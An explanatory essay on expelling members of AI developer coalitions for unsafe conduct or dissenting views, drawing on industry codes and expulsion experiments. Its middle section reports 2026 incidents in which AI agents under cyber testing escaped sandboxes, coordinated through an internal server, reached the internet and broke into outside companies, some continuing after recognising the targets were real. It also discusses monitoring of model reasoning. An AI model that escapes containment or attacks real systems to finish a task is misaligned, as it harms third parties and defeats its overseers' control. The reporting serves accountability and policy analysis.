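# Expelling members of AI developer coalitions for unsafe conduct or for dissenting views

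## AI developer coalitions and what their members can lose

Companies that build advanced AI compete with one another but also work together on safety. They have founded an industry body, signed joint pledges and begun to plan a self-regulator. An AI developer coalition is any such body or agreement through which competing developers accept common aims or rules. Each coalition needs a way to decide who may belong and on what grounds a member may lose its place.

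Unsafe conduct is an act or omission by a member that breaches a safety rule it accepted or exposes others to serious avoidable risk. An example is a company that promises to test a model before release and then skips the tests. A dissenting view is a member's stated disagreement with the coalition about how large a risk is or what to do about it. If a company ran every promised test while its chief executive told reporters that the danger was overblown, it would have dissented without doing anything unsafe. The two are harder to tell apart when a coalition has a belief requirement, which is a rule that members must state a particular opinion to join or stay.

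No AI coalition is publicly known to have expelled a developer for unsafe conduct or for dissenting views. Most of the evidence on whether expulsion works, and whether it is fair, therefore comes from older institutions such as industry codes, churches, scientific academies and the professions. How well that evidence applies to AI coalitions depends partly on what these coalitions are and what a company would lose if expelled.

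Coalitions of AI developers can take three forms. A membership body is an organisation with fees and a board, and the Frontier Model Forum is the current example. A joint pledge is a text that companies sign, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. Signatories do not have to join an organisation. A self-regulatory organisation makes rules for an industry and enforces them on its own members, sometimes under a public regulator. AI developers do not yet have one, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

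### The Frontier Model Forum

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. "Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for trade associations and business leagues, though it says that it does not lobby. Member companies fund it through fees. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, runs it under an operating board of member representatives. It works to identify good safety practice, advance the science behind it and share information among companies, governments and researchers, mainly about biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats.

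The Forum published its criteria for joining on a page titled Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*. The latest version to have come to light dates from September 2024 and has five requirements:

- A member must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or to deploy them at scale.
- It must acknowledge in public that frontier models pose risks both to public safety and to society, and it must publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks.
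- It must show that it has processes for assessing the safety of its models throughout their lifecycle, and that those processes can lead it to delay or suspend a deployment.
- It must show that it supports safety research, including evaluations by third parties and independent studies of AI's effects on society.
- It must commit to taking part in the Forum's workshops and activities, and to paying towards its safety work for at least three years.

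The capability threshold for membership moves over time. The Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for a year or more, on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of dangerous capabilities. A company could therefore stop qualifying just by falling behind.

Only the requirement to acknowledge risk publicly concerns opinion. It comes close to a belief requirement, although it governs what a company says and not what its executives think. A developer could comply while saying that the risks are small or that governments should not act on them, but one that denied the risks outright would not comply, however carefully it checked its models. The requirement also covers "societal risks", a broader category than the public safety and security threats on which the Forum now concentrates, and it is unclear whether the Forum still applies the requirement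 in those words.

The requirements on safety reviews and research come closer to covering conduct, but they concern whether a company has certain processes. A company could review a model, learn that it was dangerous, release it anyway and still have the process the Forum requires.

All five are conditions for joining. The Forum does not say whether a member must keep meeting them, or who would decide that it no longer did. Its public pages on membership, governance and information sharing contain no bylaws and no rule for removing a member. Incorporated non-profits normally have bylaws, so an unpublished removal rule may exist. If the operating board made the decision, a company's competitors would decide whether to remove it.

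The benefits of membership have become more concrete since the Forum wrote those criteria. In March 2025, members signed an agreement to share information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes three categories of it. Vulnerabilities are flaws that could defeat a model's safeguards, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) or data poisoning (tampering with a model's training material). Information about threats covers attempts to steal, break into or manipulate a model, including who is behind them and how they operate. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, offensive hacking or a model's capacity to act on its own.

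### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement at the White House. It is 308 words long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls for the industry to* (2026). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces most of the text.

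Each company commits to building four "layers of controls and audits". The first is a set of internal controls that monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. These controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should also prevent models from hacking into systems or reaching them in unintended ways. The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls work, and the third is an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing. The fourth is an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

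The Accord names no penalty for breach. The National Law Review pointed out that it creates no legal duty and puts no agency in charge of compliance, although Trump called it "morally binding". It also sets no qualifications for auditors and doesn't require their findings to be published. The secrecy is probably the bigger obstacle for a coalition that might want to discipline a member. Audit reports go to a company's own directors, so the other five signatories might never learn that the company had breached the Accord.

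David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told reporters that the Accord was "no substitute for hard law". The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, wrote in *AISN #83* that the four commitments went little further than what leading developers had already promised. It considered the regular meetings more important because they might let rivals discuss safety without fear of competition law. If so, a seat at those meetings is the most valuable part of being a signatory.

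The original text had no dates. Members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December 2026 and agreed on some dates with them, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. (The statement lists SpaceX instead of xAI, which was among the September signatories; both are Elon Musk's companies.) By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies promise only that they "will aim to" have their independent board committees meet by the same January date to review compliance. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) also lists roadmaps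 for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of December, which are not mentioned in the passages CNA quoted.

Semafor reported that the December meeting "adds heft to the agreement", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). It does so in one useful respect, because a company with no external auditor on 1 January 2027 will have missed a commitment, and establishing this won't require judging how dangerous its models are. The consequences are still unsettled. None of the accounts of the meeting mentions a sanction, and The News International observed that the Accord itself was unclear about the repercussions of non-compliance.

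Other pledges have followed. In November 2026, ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, joined six governments in the "Paris call for AI safety and security". According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies promised to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong, but it was not yet clear how anyone would enforce this. On 4 December, executives from several of the same developers attended the Buckingham Palace launch of King Charles III's Dumfries House Principles, which include a "proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms" for those who build and deploy AI. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) noted that the principles are not meant to shape future regulation.

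### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing people familiar with the plan, that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its model is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates and disciplines US brokerage firms.

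The Authority does not appear to have launched and is best treated as a plan for now. A news aggregator claimed that it launched in October 2026, but no known announcement from any of the three companies confirms this.

The fullest account of the Authority's intended work is in Chinese, in 李's summary of The Information's reporting for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The Authority would support third-party testing of models before deployment, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and accredit independent auditors. The working group had not agreed on whether the Authority should test models itself, since a US government centre already does some of that work.

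There is almost no information on the questions that bear on expulsion. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, found no account of the enforcement powers the body would have. According to 李, the planners had not settled how membership would work or whom the standards would cover. They did not expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or most developers of open-source models, though the standards might later cover such companies if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worried that the plan would create a barrier to entry, a concern that is close to the charge that large developers are forming a cartel.

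The choice of leaders could matter as much as the written rules. A chair from outside the industry would at least not be a rival of the accused company. People under discussion for senior posts included Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, though the working group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

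The three companies originally wanted a body with federal oversight. According to 李, that plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, and the White House then told the three to agree on standards among themselves first. Meta and Nvidia signed the Accord within days of these reports, even though both had disagreed openly with other signatories about what governments should do.

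### What counts as expulsion

Expulsion is the removal of a member against its will. Refusing a company's application denies it a benefit it never had. Suspension is temporary, and the member returns when a set period ends or when it has fixed the problem. Resignation is the member's own choice. A company may also choose not to join. Google and Meta did not sign the Paris call, but they still could, because it remains open to new endorsements.

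These categories overlap in practice. A member that knows it will lose an expulsion vote may resign first, and outsiders will record the departure as voluntary. To avoid a quarrel, a coalition could let a membership lapse when a company's three-year funding commitment ran out, or decide that the company's models no longer counted as frontier. Members can also start a new body and leave someone out of it. Microsoft co-founded the Forum but is not among the three companies planning the Standards Authority. Nothing suggests that those three wanted to exclude it, but a company could be left out in this way without a vote to remove it. A count of formal expulsions would miss all of these cases.

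It is unclear what expulsion from a pledge would involve. The Accord has no membership list and no procedure for removing a signatory. The administration could in effect expel a company by no longer inviting it to the meetings, or the other signatories could do so by publicly declaring that they no longer considered it one of them.

### What a company would lose, and what it would keep

The most practical loss is shared threat information, and among the three coalitions only the Forum is known to have a formal agreement for exchanging it. An expelled member would presumably stop receiving warnings about new jailbreaks, attackers and dangerous capabilities, though the Forum has not published its terms for leaving the agreement. The remaining members would also lose the company's own reports, which could matter to them because a jailbreak that works on one developer's model may work on another's.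 If the coalition had expelled the company for carelessness, its models might be the ones the others most needed to hear about.

An expelled company would also lose its say in making rules. It would lose any seat it holds on the Forum's operating board, or its place at the Accord's meetings on standards and best practices. The loss would matter most in the Standards Authority, if that body is created with roughly its reported functions. Governments, insurers or large customers might come to rely on its tests and the auditors it accredits, which would leave an expelled developer working under rules its competitors wrote.

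The loss of reputation is harder to estimate. The Forum seeks members with "a proven commitment to AI safety", so membership is a kind of endorsement. Zuckerberg said that the Accord's commitments "should give people more confidence" in the technology. Expulsion would turn that endorsement into a warning, provided that customers, investors and officials noticed it and believed the reason given. The damage would also depend on how many coalitions acted together. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic belong to the Forum, have signed the Accord and are planning the Authority, so a company that lost their trust in one coalition might lose it in all three.

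Expulsion would not stop a company from building models. It would keep its staff, code, data centres and customers. Expulsion from FINRA has a greater effect because US law requires most firms that trade securities for the public to belong to it, so an expelled broker can't stay in that business. No law requires a company to join an AI coalition before training or selling a model, and the Authority's founders now intend to launch it without government oversight. Other members could also refuse to sell an expelled company chips or computing power, which Nvidia and Google both supply. That refusal would be a group boycott, separate from the expulsion, and competition law may forbid it.

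Expelling a company from a pledge also has the odd effect of releasing it from the commitment it broke. The Accord binds signatories only by their promise, so a company expelled for failing to hire an auditor would no longer be committed to hiring one and could go on developing the same models.

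## Unsafe conduct as a ground for expulsion

A safety coalition exists to reduce a danger, so its members have a reason to expel one that adds to the danger. But people call very different things unsafe. In 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all broke into the computer systems of outside organisations during security tests. The companies were at fault in different ways, and they responded differently once they knew.

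### Defining unsafe conduct

Unsafe conduct, whether it breaks an accepted safety rule or exposes others to serious avoidable risk, does not require actual harm. A company that skips a promised test has acted unsafely even if the model turns out to be harmless. Harm does not prove unsafe conduct either. Five things often get run together:

- An accident without fault is harm that occurs even though the company took the precautions a careful developer would have taken, given what anyone knew at the time. It falls outside the definition.
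- Negligence is a failure to take those precautions. The company need not have intended the harm or foreseen it in detail.
- Breach of an accepted rule means doing what a written rule forbids or leaving out what it requires. Nobody has to show that the breach was dangerous or careless.
- Concealment is knowingly withholding facts about a danger from those entitled to them, such as victims, authorities or the coalition. A company that has not yet discovered a problem cannot conceal it.
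- Failure to repair a known fault means leaving a danger in place after learning of it and having time to fix it.

One event can fit several of these descriptions. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* described a lapse that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, which Anthropic revealed in its own risk report. If a coalition had required bioweapon filters on all use, the lapse would have breached its rule even if no contractor asked a dangerous question. Negligence would be harder to prove, because it would require showing that a careful company would have noticed the lapse sooner.

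A coalition also has to decide whether a member is responsible for what its models and contractors do, since they are not members themselves. Three of the four companies ran the tests in question with Irregular, an Israeli firm that evaluates the security of AI systems, and Irregular's test environments were at fault. If a coalition excused every contractor's mistake, developers could escape responsibility for their riskiest tests by outsourcing them. It makes more sense to judge a developer on whether it checked the contractor's setup, watched the tests and acted on what it saw.

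Disreputable conduct is different from unsafe conduct. A company may embarrass its fellow members through a lawsuit over layoffs, aggressive lobbying or an executive's personal misconduct without adding to the danger the coalition exists to reduce. One test is whether the conduct would still do harm if nobody outside the company found out about it. A badly sealed test environment would still threaten strangers' computers, while an embarrassing remark would do no damage. The distinction also protects dissenters, because unpopular opinions can embarrass a coalition too.

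### The break-ins of 2026

OpenAI's case was the most serious. The company was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 difficult hacking tasks, inside sandboxes (isolated virtual computers). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents (models acting by themselves over many steps) used an internal software server as a message board. They exploited unknown flaws in the server to reach the internet and then searched outside systems for answers. From 11 July they ran their own code at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they reached 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

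Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, noted that OpenAI discovered it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI says it made the connection on 20 July, a day before it told the public, so the gap between the announcements was not concealment.

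The evidence of negligence is stronger. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. Responders traced a 27 June monitoring alert to the message board, but on-call staff decided that the test could continue. OpenAI had systems for monitoring its models' written reasoning but did not run them on these tests. It later calculated that the current version of this monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI admitted a failing in its blog post, where it wrote that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response. In the technical report published the same day, as Axios quotes it, the company wrote only that they "could have triggered an earlier response".

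It is less clear whether OpenAI failed to repair a known fault. On 5 July it opened a security incident, then closed one route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server. Testing then resumed, and by 8 July agents had found another way onto the internet through the same server. The managers handling the incident did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, although colleagues had seen it weeks earlier. A coalition would have to decide whether to treat a company as knowing what one of its teams knows. It probably should, at least where the team had a duty to report, because otherwise a company could use poor internal communication as a defence.

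Afterwards, OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible, delayed major training runs and isolated its test systems more tightly. It now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of models above a set capability level whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

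OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. The company began the review on 23 July, halted its cyber evaluations that day and had identified three incidents by the next day. In each incident, the model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but Irregular's environment had a live connection that neither firm knew about.

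One model attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and continued after recognising in its reasoning that the system was real. Another uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. A third scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic contacted the affected organisations on 27 July but had reached only two of them when it published its account three days later.

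That account was incomplete and, in one respect, too favourable. While gathering records in August for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, Anthropic found transcripts that its first search had missed, including a fourth break-in from January 2026. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. It also withdrew its suggestion that the models had attacked real targets because they thought the targets were simulated. It now thought the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the targets were real and had been willing to risk harm to complete the task.

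Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused outside cyber testing of unreleased models and built a system that blocks escape attempts as they happen. Before letting outside cyber tests resume, it also asked every organisation testing such models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices. Criticism continued, and a letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives objected that the earliest of the three incidents went undetected for about three months and that nothing suggested Anthropic would have caught them without OpenAI's disclosure.

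Meta's case became public through the press. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cited unnamed people who said the Muse Spark 1.1 model had entered a company's systems and changed them. Meta confirmed a breach on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Meta attributed the problem to a configuration error by Irregular and promised a "full retrospective", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing*. That article mentions no changes to Meta's own procedures, only Irregular's assurance that no issues remained open. Huo's *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (2026) called Meta's statement "very brief and vague".

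Google took the longest to speak publicly. Its Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May, guessing a password in one case and using login details it found online in the other two. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Irregular, Google's testing partner, told Google at the end of July, and that Google confirmed the incidents only after The Wall Street Journal revealed them in September. Google said the model had stopped each time it recognised a real company, and that it saw no need for a public announcement because no damage had occurred. It did make sure the three companies knew, and a spokesperson said it had notified authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*. The changes Google described were Irregular's. It said it had worked with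 the firm on new processes, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*.

| Developer | Break-ins | Company learned | Public learned of its role | First public source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2026 | 20 July | 21 July | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | January 2026, and from April | 24 July; August for the fourth | 30 July; September for the fourth | Anthropic |
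| Meta | Date not public | Late July | Early August | Press report |
| Google | May 2026 | End of July | 18 September | Press report |

### Expelling members for any serious incident

If coalitions expelled every member whose model has broken into an outside organisation, the White House Accord would lose four of its six signatories, leaving Nvidia and xAI. The Frontier Model Forum would lose three of its four founders, and the planned Standards Authority would lose all three companies behind it. The rule would exclude the developers with the most capable models, whose conduct matters most.

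Such a rule would also fall hardest on the companies that had been most open. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, added 91 pages of analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's missed warnings comes from OpenAI. Google and Meta released a few sentences each. A panel working from the public record would therefore have extensive evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic and very little about Google and Meta, and it would not know which company had been the most careless.

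OpenAI's announcement also led the other developers to find their own problems. Anthropic started looking two days later. Irregular told Google about the May breaches after learning of the attack on Hugging Face, and ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular told all the affected developers in late July. The first two victims that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. If fear of expulsion had kept OpenAI quiet, those organisations might have gone on using compromised passwords.

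Disclosure already exposes companies to legal and political pressure. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, other states asked it to preserve documents, and Senator Bernie Sanders demanded that OpenAI and Anthropic pause development. Expulsion might add little to those pressures, since both companies disclosed despite the prospect of them. OpenAI also had less choice than Anthropic, because Hugging Face had already discovered the attack and might have traced it. Nobody has measured how much the threat of expulsion would discourage AI companies from reporting. The risk of discouraging them is greatest where the victim has noticed nothing and the company could stay silent with few consequences.

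### Negligence, repetition or concealment

Negligence is the most natural ground for expulsion because it ties the penalty to blame, but judging it requires a standard of care. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and the same weakness in Irregular's setup affected Meta and Google. Any of the three could argue that it was no more careless than its rivals. The argument is weak because a whole industry can be careless at once, but a panel of those rivals might find it persuasive.

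A coalition can avoid part of this problem by writing the precautions down. The practices that Anthropic now asks of outside testers would be a reasonable start. They include cutting tests off from the internet by default, checking that isolation before every evaluation, telling the model which systems it may attack, and stopping a run that goes beyond them. Testers should also confirm that a task is solvable, because 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during OpenAI's incident came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Once a member has accepted such a list, an investigator can look for a record of each check instead of arguing about what a careful company would have done. A checklist won't catch everything, though, since OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before the agents escaped from it.

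Repeated incidents help distinguish careless companies from unlucky ones, but a simple count would mislead. Anthropic's four break-ins involved seven test runs, all in environments built by the same partner and all before Anthropic knew about the open connection, so they are better seen as one undiscovered fault than as seven offences. A simple count would also penalise companies that test more and search their records harder. The count should begin when a company learns of a fault, because any repetition after that means the company has failed to fix it.

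Even then, people will dispute whether a company that received a warning knew about the fault. OpenAI's staff saw the 27 June alert and judged it tolerable. Anthropic has reported that its reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Neither company ignored a fault that it had clearly recognised. A workable rule would give the company written notice and a deadline for the repair, so that it could not excuse a later failure as a misunderstanding. But the first incident might be a catastrophe, so a coalition would also need some power to act at once when a company had knowingly taken an extreme risk.

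Concealment is the ground for expulsion with the best effect on incentives, because a company can always avoid it by reporting. It is also the hardest to detect. The Google case shows that whether silence is a breach depends on the wording of the rule. Google told the victims and, by its own account, the authorities, but not the public, because it judged the incidents harmless. No rule required publication, so expelling Google for that judgement would come close to expelling it for a dissenting view. If Google had accepted a duty to report every unauthorised entry publicly within, say, ten days, not telling the public would have been a breach, whatever Google thought of the risk.

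The duty could require members to tell victims and the coalition promptly and publish later. Companies sometimes have good reasons to hold back details, as Anthropic did when it withheld transcripts to protect the organisations affected. The rule should also forgive honest mistakes in early reports. Anthropic's first account was wrong partly because it wanted to publish quickly, and a company that could lose its membership over such an error would delay its report until its lawyers were certain.

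A common objection to all of these triggers is that outsiders can rarely prove what a company knew or how careful it was. The company holds the logs, employs the witnesses, and can choose what investigators see. According to Fortune, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excluded the warnings of May and June. Those warnings are public because OpenAI disclosed them.

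The objection is weaker where someone outside the company holds a dated record. Irregular's notices could establish when Meta and Google learned of their breaches. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported unauthorised actions by an Anthropic model in the institute's own tests, so that evidence did not originate with the developer. A coalition can also make access a condition of membership. Anthropic's later agreement with METR covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information, initially for eight weeks. If members had promised that much access in advance, refusing it would itself be a breach that the coalition could prove. The standard of proof for removing a member is a matter for the coalition's procedure.

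Concealing a safety failure, or not fixing it after being notified, is a better ground for expulsion than negligence alone. A negligent company that reports what happened and fixes the fault is usually more useful to the other members if it stays, because they can learn from its mistake and press it to keep the fix in place.

### The missed Seoul deadline

Some breaches, such as a missed deadline, can be established without investigating a member's care or intent. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and a few more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set out what level of severe risk the company would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level.

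Several signatories of the Seoul commitments missed the deadline for publishing a safety framework. The French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu had published nothing by then. xAI had issued a draft that applied only to future models and said it would revise it within three months. It missed that deadline too, and published a finished framework in August 2025. The task was feasible, since Anthropic had published the first version of its policy in September 2023, before the commitments were made. It is unclear whether Mistral and Zhipu have since published frameworks that would satisfy the commitment.

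No signatory is known to have lost its place for missing the deadline. Like the Accord, the commitments had no penalty, and missing the date did not stop xAI from later signing the Accord or Mistral from joining the Paris call. The breach was easy to prove, but late publication endangers nobody by itself, and a company could have met the deadline with an almost empty document. A proportionate response would have been to name the late companies, set a new date, and reserve expulsion for any that still refused to publish.

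## Whether the threat of expulsion changes what companies do

The argument for expelling unsafe members has four premises:

- Members of a coalition share a reputation, so one member's bad conduct harms all of them.
- Without sanctions, some members will free ride. They will enjoy the group's reputation or protection without bearing the cost of its rules.
- A credible threat of expulsion changes what members do.
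- The gain from that change is greater than the loss of influence over any company the coalition expels.

### Shared reputation and free riding

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox's 2000 study of the code the industry adopted in response.

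AI developers probably share a reputation less than commodity makers do. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, argues that companies are most likely to be lumped together when they make commodities, which other firms process before consumers see them. She suggests the public is kinder to drug makers because patients experience the benefits of medicines directly. AI developers sell to the public under their own brand names, so customers can tell them apart. One developer's accident affects the others more through legislation, since a law passed in response would bind them too.

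A coalition that expels members to protect a shared reputation may also expel the wrong ones. Overfishing directly hurts the people who fish, but King and Lenox point out that pollution hurt chemical companies only through their public reputation. The companies' trade association could therefore protect them by improving the industry's image without reducing pollution. An AI coalition with the same motive might expel a company whose accident became public and keep a more careless one that had stayed out of the news. But AI developers do have some direct stake in each other's safety, because one company's models can attack systems that the others use.

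The second premise covers two problems inside a coalition. Adverse selection means that a weakly enforced code tends to attract the companies that most need cover for poor conduct. Moral hazard arises after a company joins. It already has the credit for membership, so it has less reason to make the effort the code requires.

Companies outside the coalition can also free ride, and expulsion does not affect them. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, observes that US antitrust law stops an industry from forcing its standards on outsiders, and that a member can avoid punishment by resigning. An expelled company becomes another outsider and still benefits from any trust that the remaining members earn for the industry.

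### When the threat is large enough

Whether a threat of expulsion deters a self-interested company depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the coalition detects a breach, *V* the value of membership to the company, and *C* the cost of complying. The company complies when:

*p* × *V* ≥ *C*

Suppose a developer values its coalition membership at $100 million, would have to spend $40 million on the precautions the coalition requires, and has a 30% chance of being caught if it skips them. Its expected loss from skipping them is 30% of $100 million, or $30 million. This is less than the $40 million it would save, so the threat of expulsion wouldn't deter it. The coalition could deter it by raising the chance of detection above 40%, or by making membership worth at least $134 million.

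Detection deters a company only if the coalition punishes the members it catches. If the coalition expels half of them, the company's chance of losing its membership falls to 0.15 and its expected loss to $15 million. Suspension deters even less. If the $100 million represents ten equally valuable years of membership, a two-year suspension costs the company $20 million, so it would cheat even if it were certain to be caught.

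Monitoring can raise *p* to at most 1, so it cannot make a company comply if compliance costs more than membership is worth. Such a company does better by leaving. This limits what AI coalitions can enforce through expulsion alone. Hiring an auditor or reporting an incident is cheap for a large developer. But the precaution that might matter most in an emergency is holding back a major model for several months, which could cost the developer far more than a seat at the Frontier Model Forum is worth.

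The condition describes a company that cares only about money. Some executives would take the precautions without a threat, because they fear the danger or expect an accident to cost more. Others may misjudge how likely they are to be caught. The formula is most useful for finding the weak point in a threat, which differs between coalitions.

### Expulsion in the laboratory

Economists have tested the third premise in settings where detection is certain. In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005) divided 128 Brown University students into groups of 16. In each of 15 rounds, every player received ten experimental dollars and chose how much to put into a common fund. Each dollar in the fund paid each of the 16 members 20 cents, for a total of $3.20, so contributing a dollar benefited the group but lost the contributor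 80 cents. A selfish player would contribute nothing and still receive a share of what the others put in.

When groups could not remove anyone, players contributed 67% of their money in the first round, 31% by the third, and 8% in the last.

Other groups could vote to expel members after every round except the last. If at least half of the members voted against a player, that player moved permanently to a second group, whose members received half the income and could not vote. Everyone who had voted for a successful expulsion paid a small fee. In groups playing under this rule for the first time, contributions began at 83% or 87% and then rose. In groups playing under it for a second time, every remaining member contributed everything in rounds ten through thirteen.

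In Cinyabuguma and colleagues' experiment, most of the effect came from the threat of expulsion, since groups expelled fewer than three of their 16 members on average. Players who received some votes, but too few to remove them, usually responded by contributing more. Everyone expelled was either the lowest contributor or a next-lowest one removed in the same round. Average earnings were higher than in the groups without expulsion, even with the expelled players included.

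The deterrence condition explains much of this. In a group where everyone contributed fully, each member earned $32 a round, while an expelled player who kept everything could expect about $5. Expulsion therefore cost a player about $27 for every remaining round. Holding back the full $10 contribution gained a player only $8, because the player received $2 less from the common fund. Contributions fell sharply in the last round, when no vote would follow.

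Cinyabuguma and colleagues took the collapse as a sign that fear had kept contributions high and that the players had not learned to trust one another. Contributions fell much less at the end of other experiments where players could talk to each other or high contributors ended up together. An AI coalition that relied mainly on expulsion could have the same problem when its members expected it to dissolve or when a fixed commitment was about to end.

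The threat also succeeded partly because players saw exactly what everyone had contributed and an expelled player could no longer affect the group. Real coalitions lack both features, since AI developers can hide a skipped test and an expelled developer could still cause an accident that harmed its former partners.

### The chemical industry's code without expulsions

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body for the industry, started Responsible Care in October 1989. Every member had to adopt its ten principles and six codes, which contained over 100 management practices. The codes specified what companies had to organise, but not what results they had to achieve. For example, a company had to pursue "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but it chose the amount and could arguably have complied by saving office paper. The White House Accord similarly requires controls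 and auditors without specifying how safe a model must be.

Companies assessed their own progress each year and sent the association reports signed by their chief executives. The association's stated policy was to revoke the membership of any company that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never expelled one. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

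King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked anyway, using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 were by 1996. The facilities had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the US Environmental Protection Agency. The researchers weighted 246 of these chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for a facility of its size in the same part of the industry in the same year.

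When the programme began, its members polluted more than comparable companies and tended to work in the more polluting parts of the industry. That fits adverse selection, though King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join later or that clean ones left. Big, well-known companies also joined more often, as one would expect, since they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

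Membership in Responsible Care brought no measurable improvement. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and they fell faster after 1990 because non-members improved more quickly. Members improved no faster than they had before the programme existed. In some of the statistical models they improved more slowly than non-members, but that difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies. It is therefore safer to conclude that the programme had no visible benefit than that it did harm.

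The study has other limits. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier. The codes also covered more than emissions. Nash describes interviews at 16 mid-sized companies, where researchers found that nearly all had involved employees more in community relations and all had begun to demand more of their distributors.

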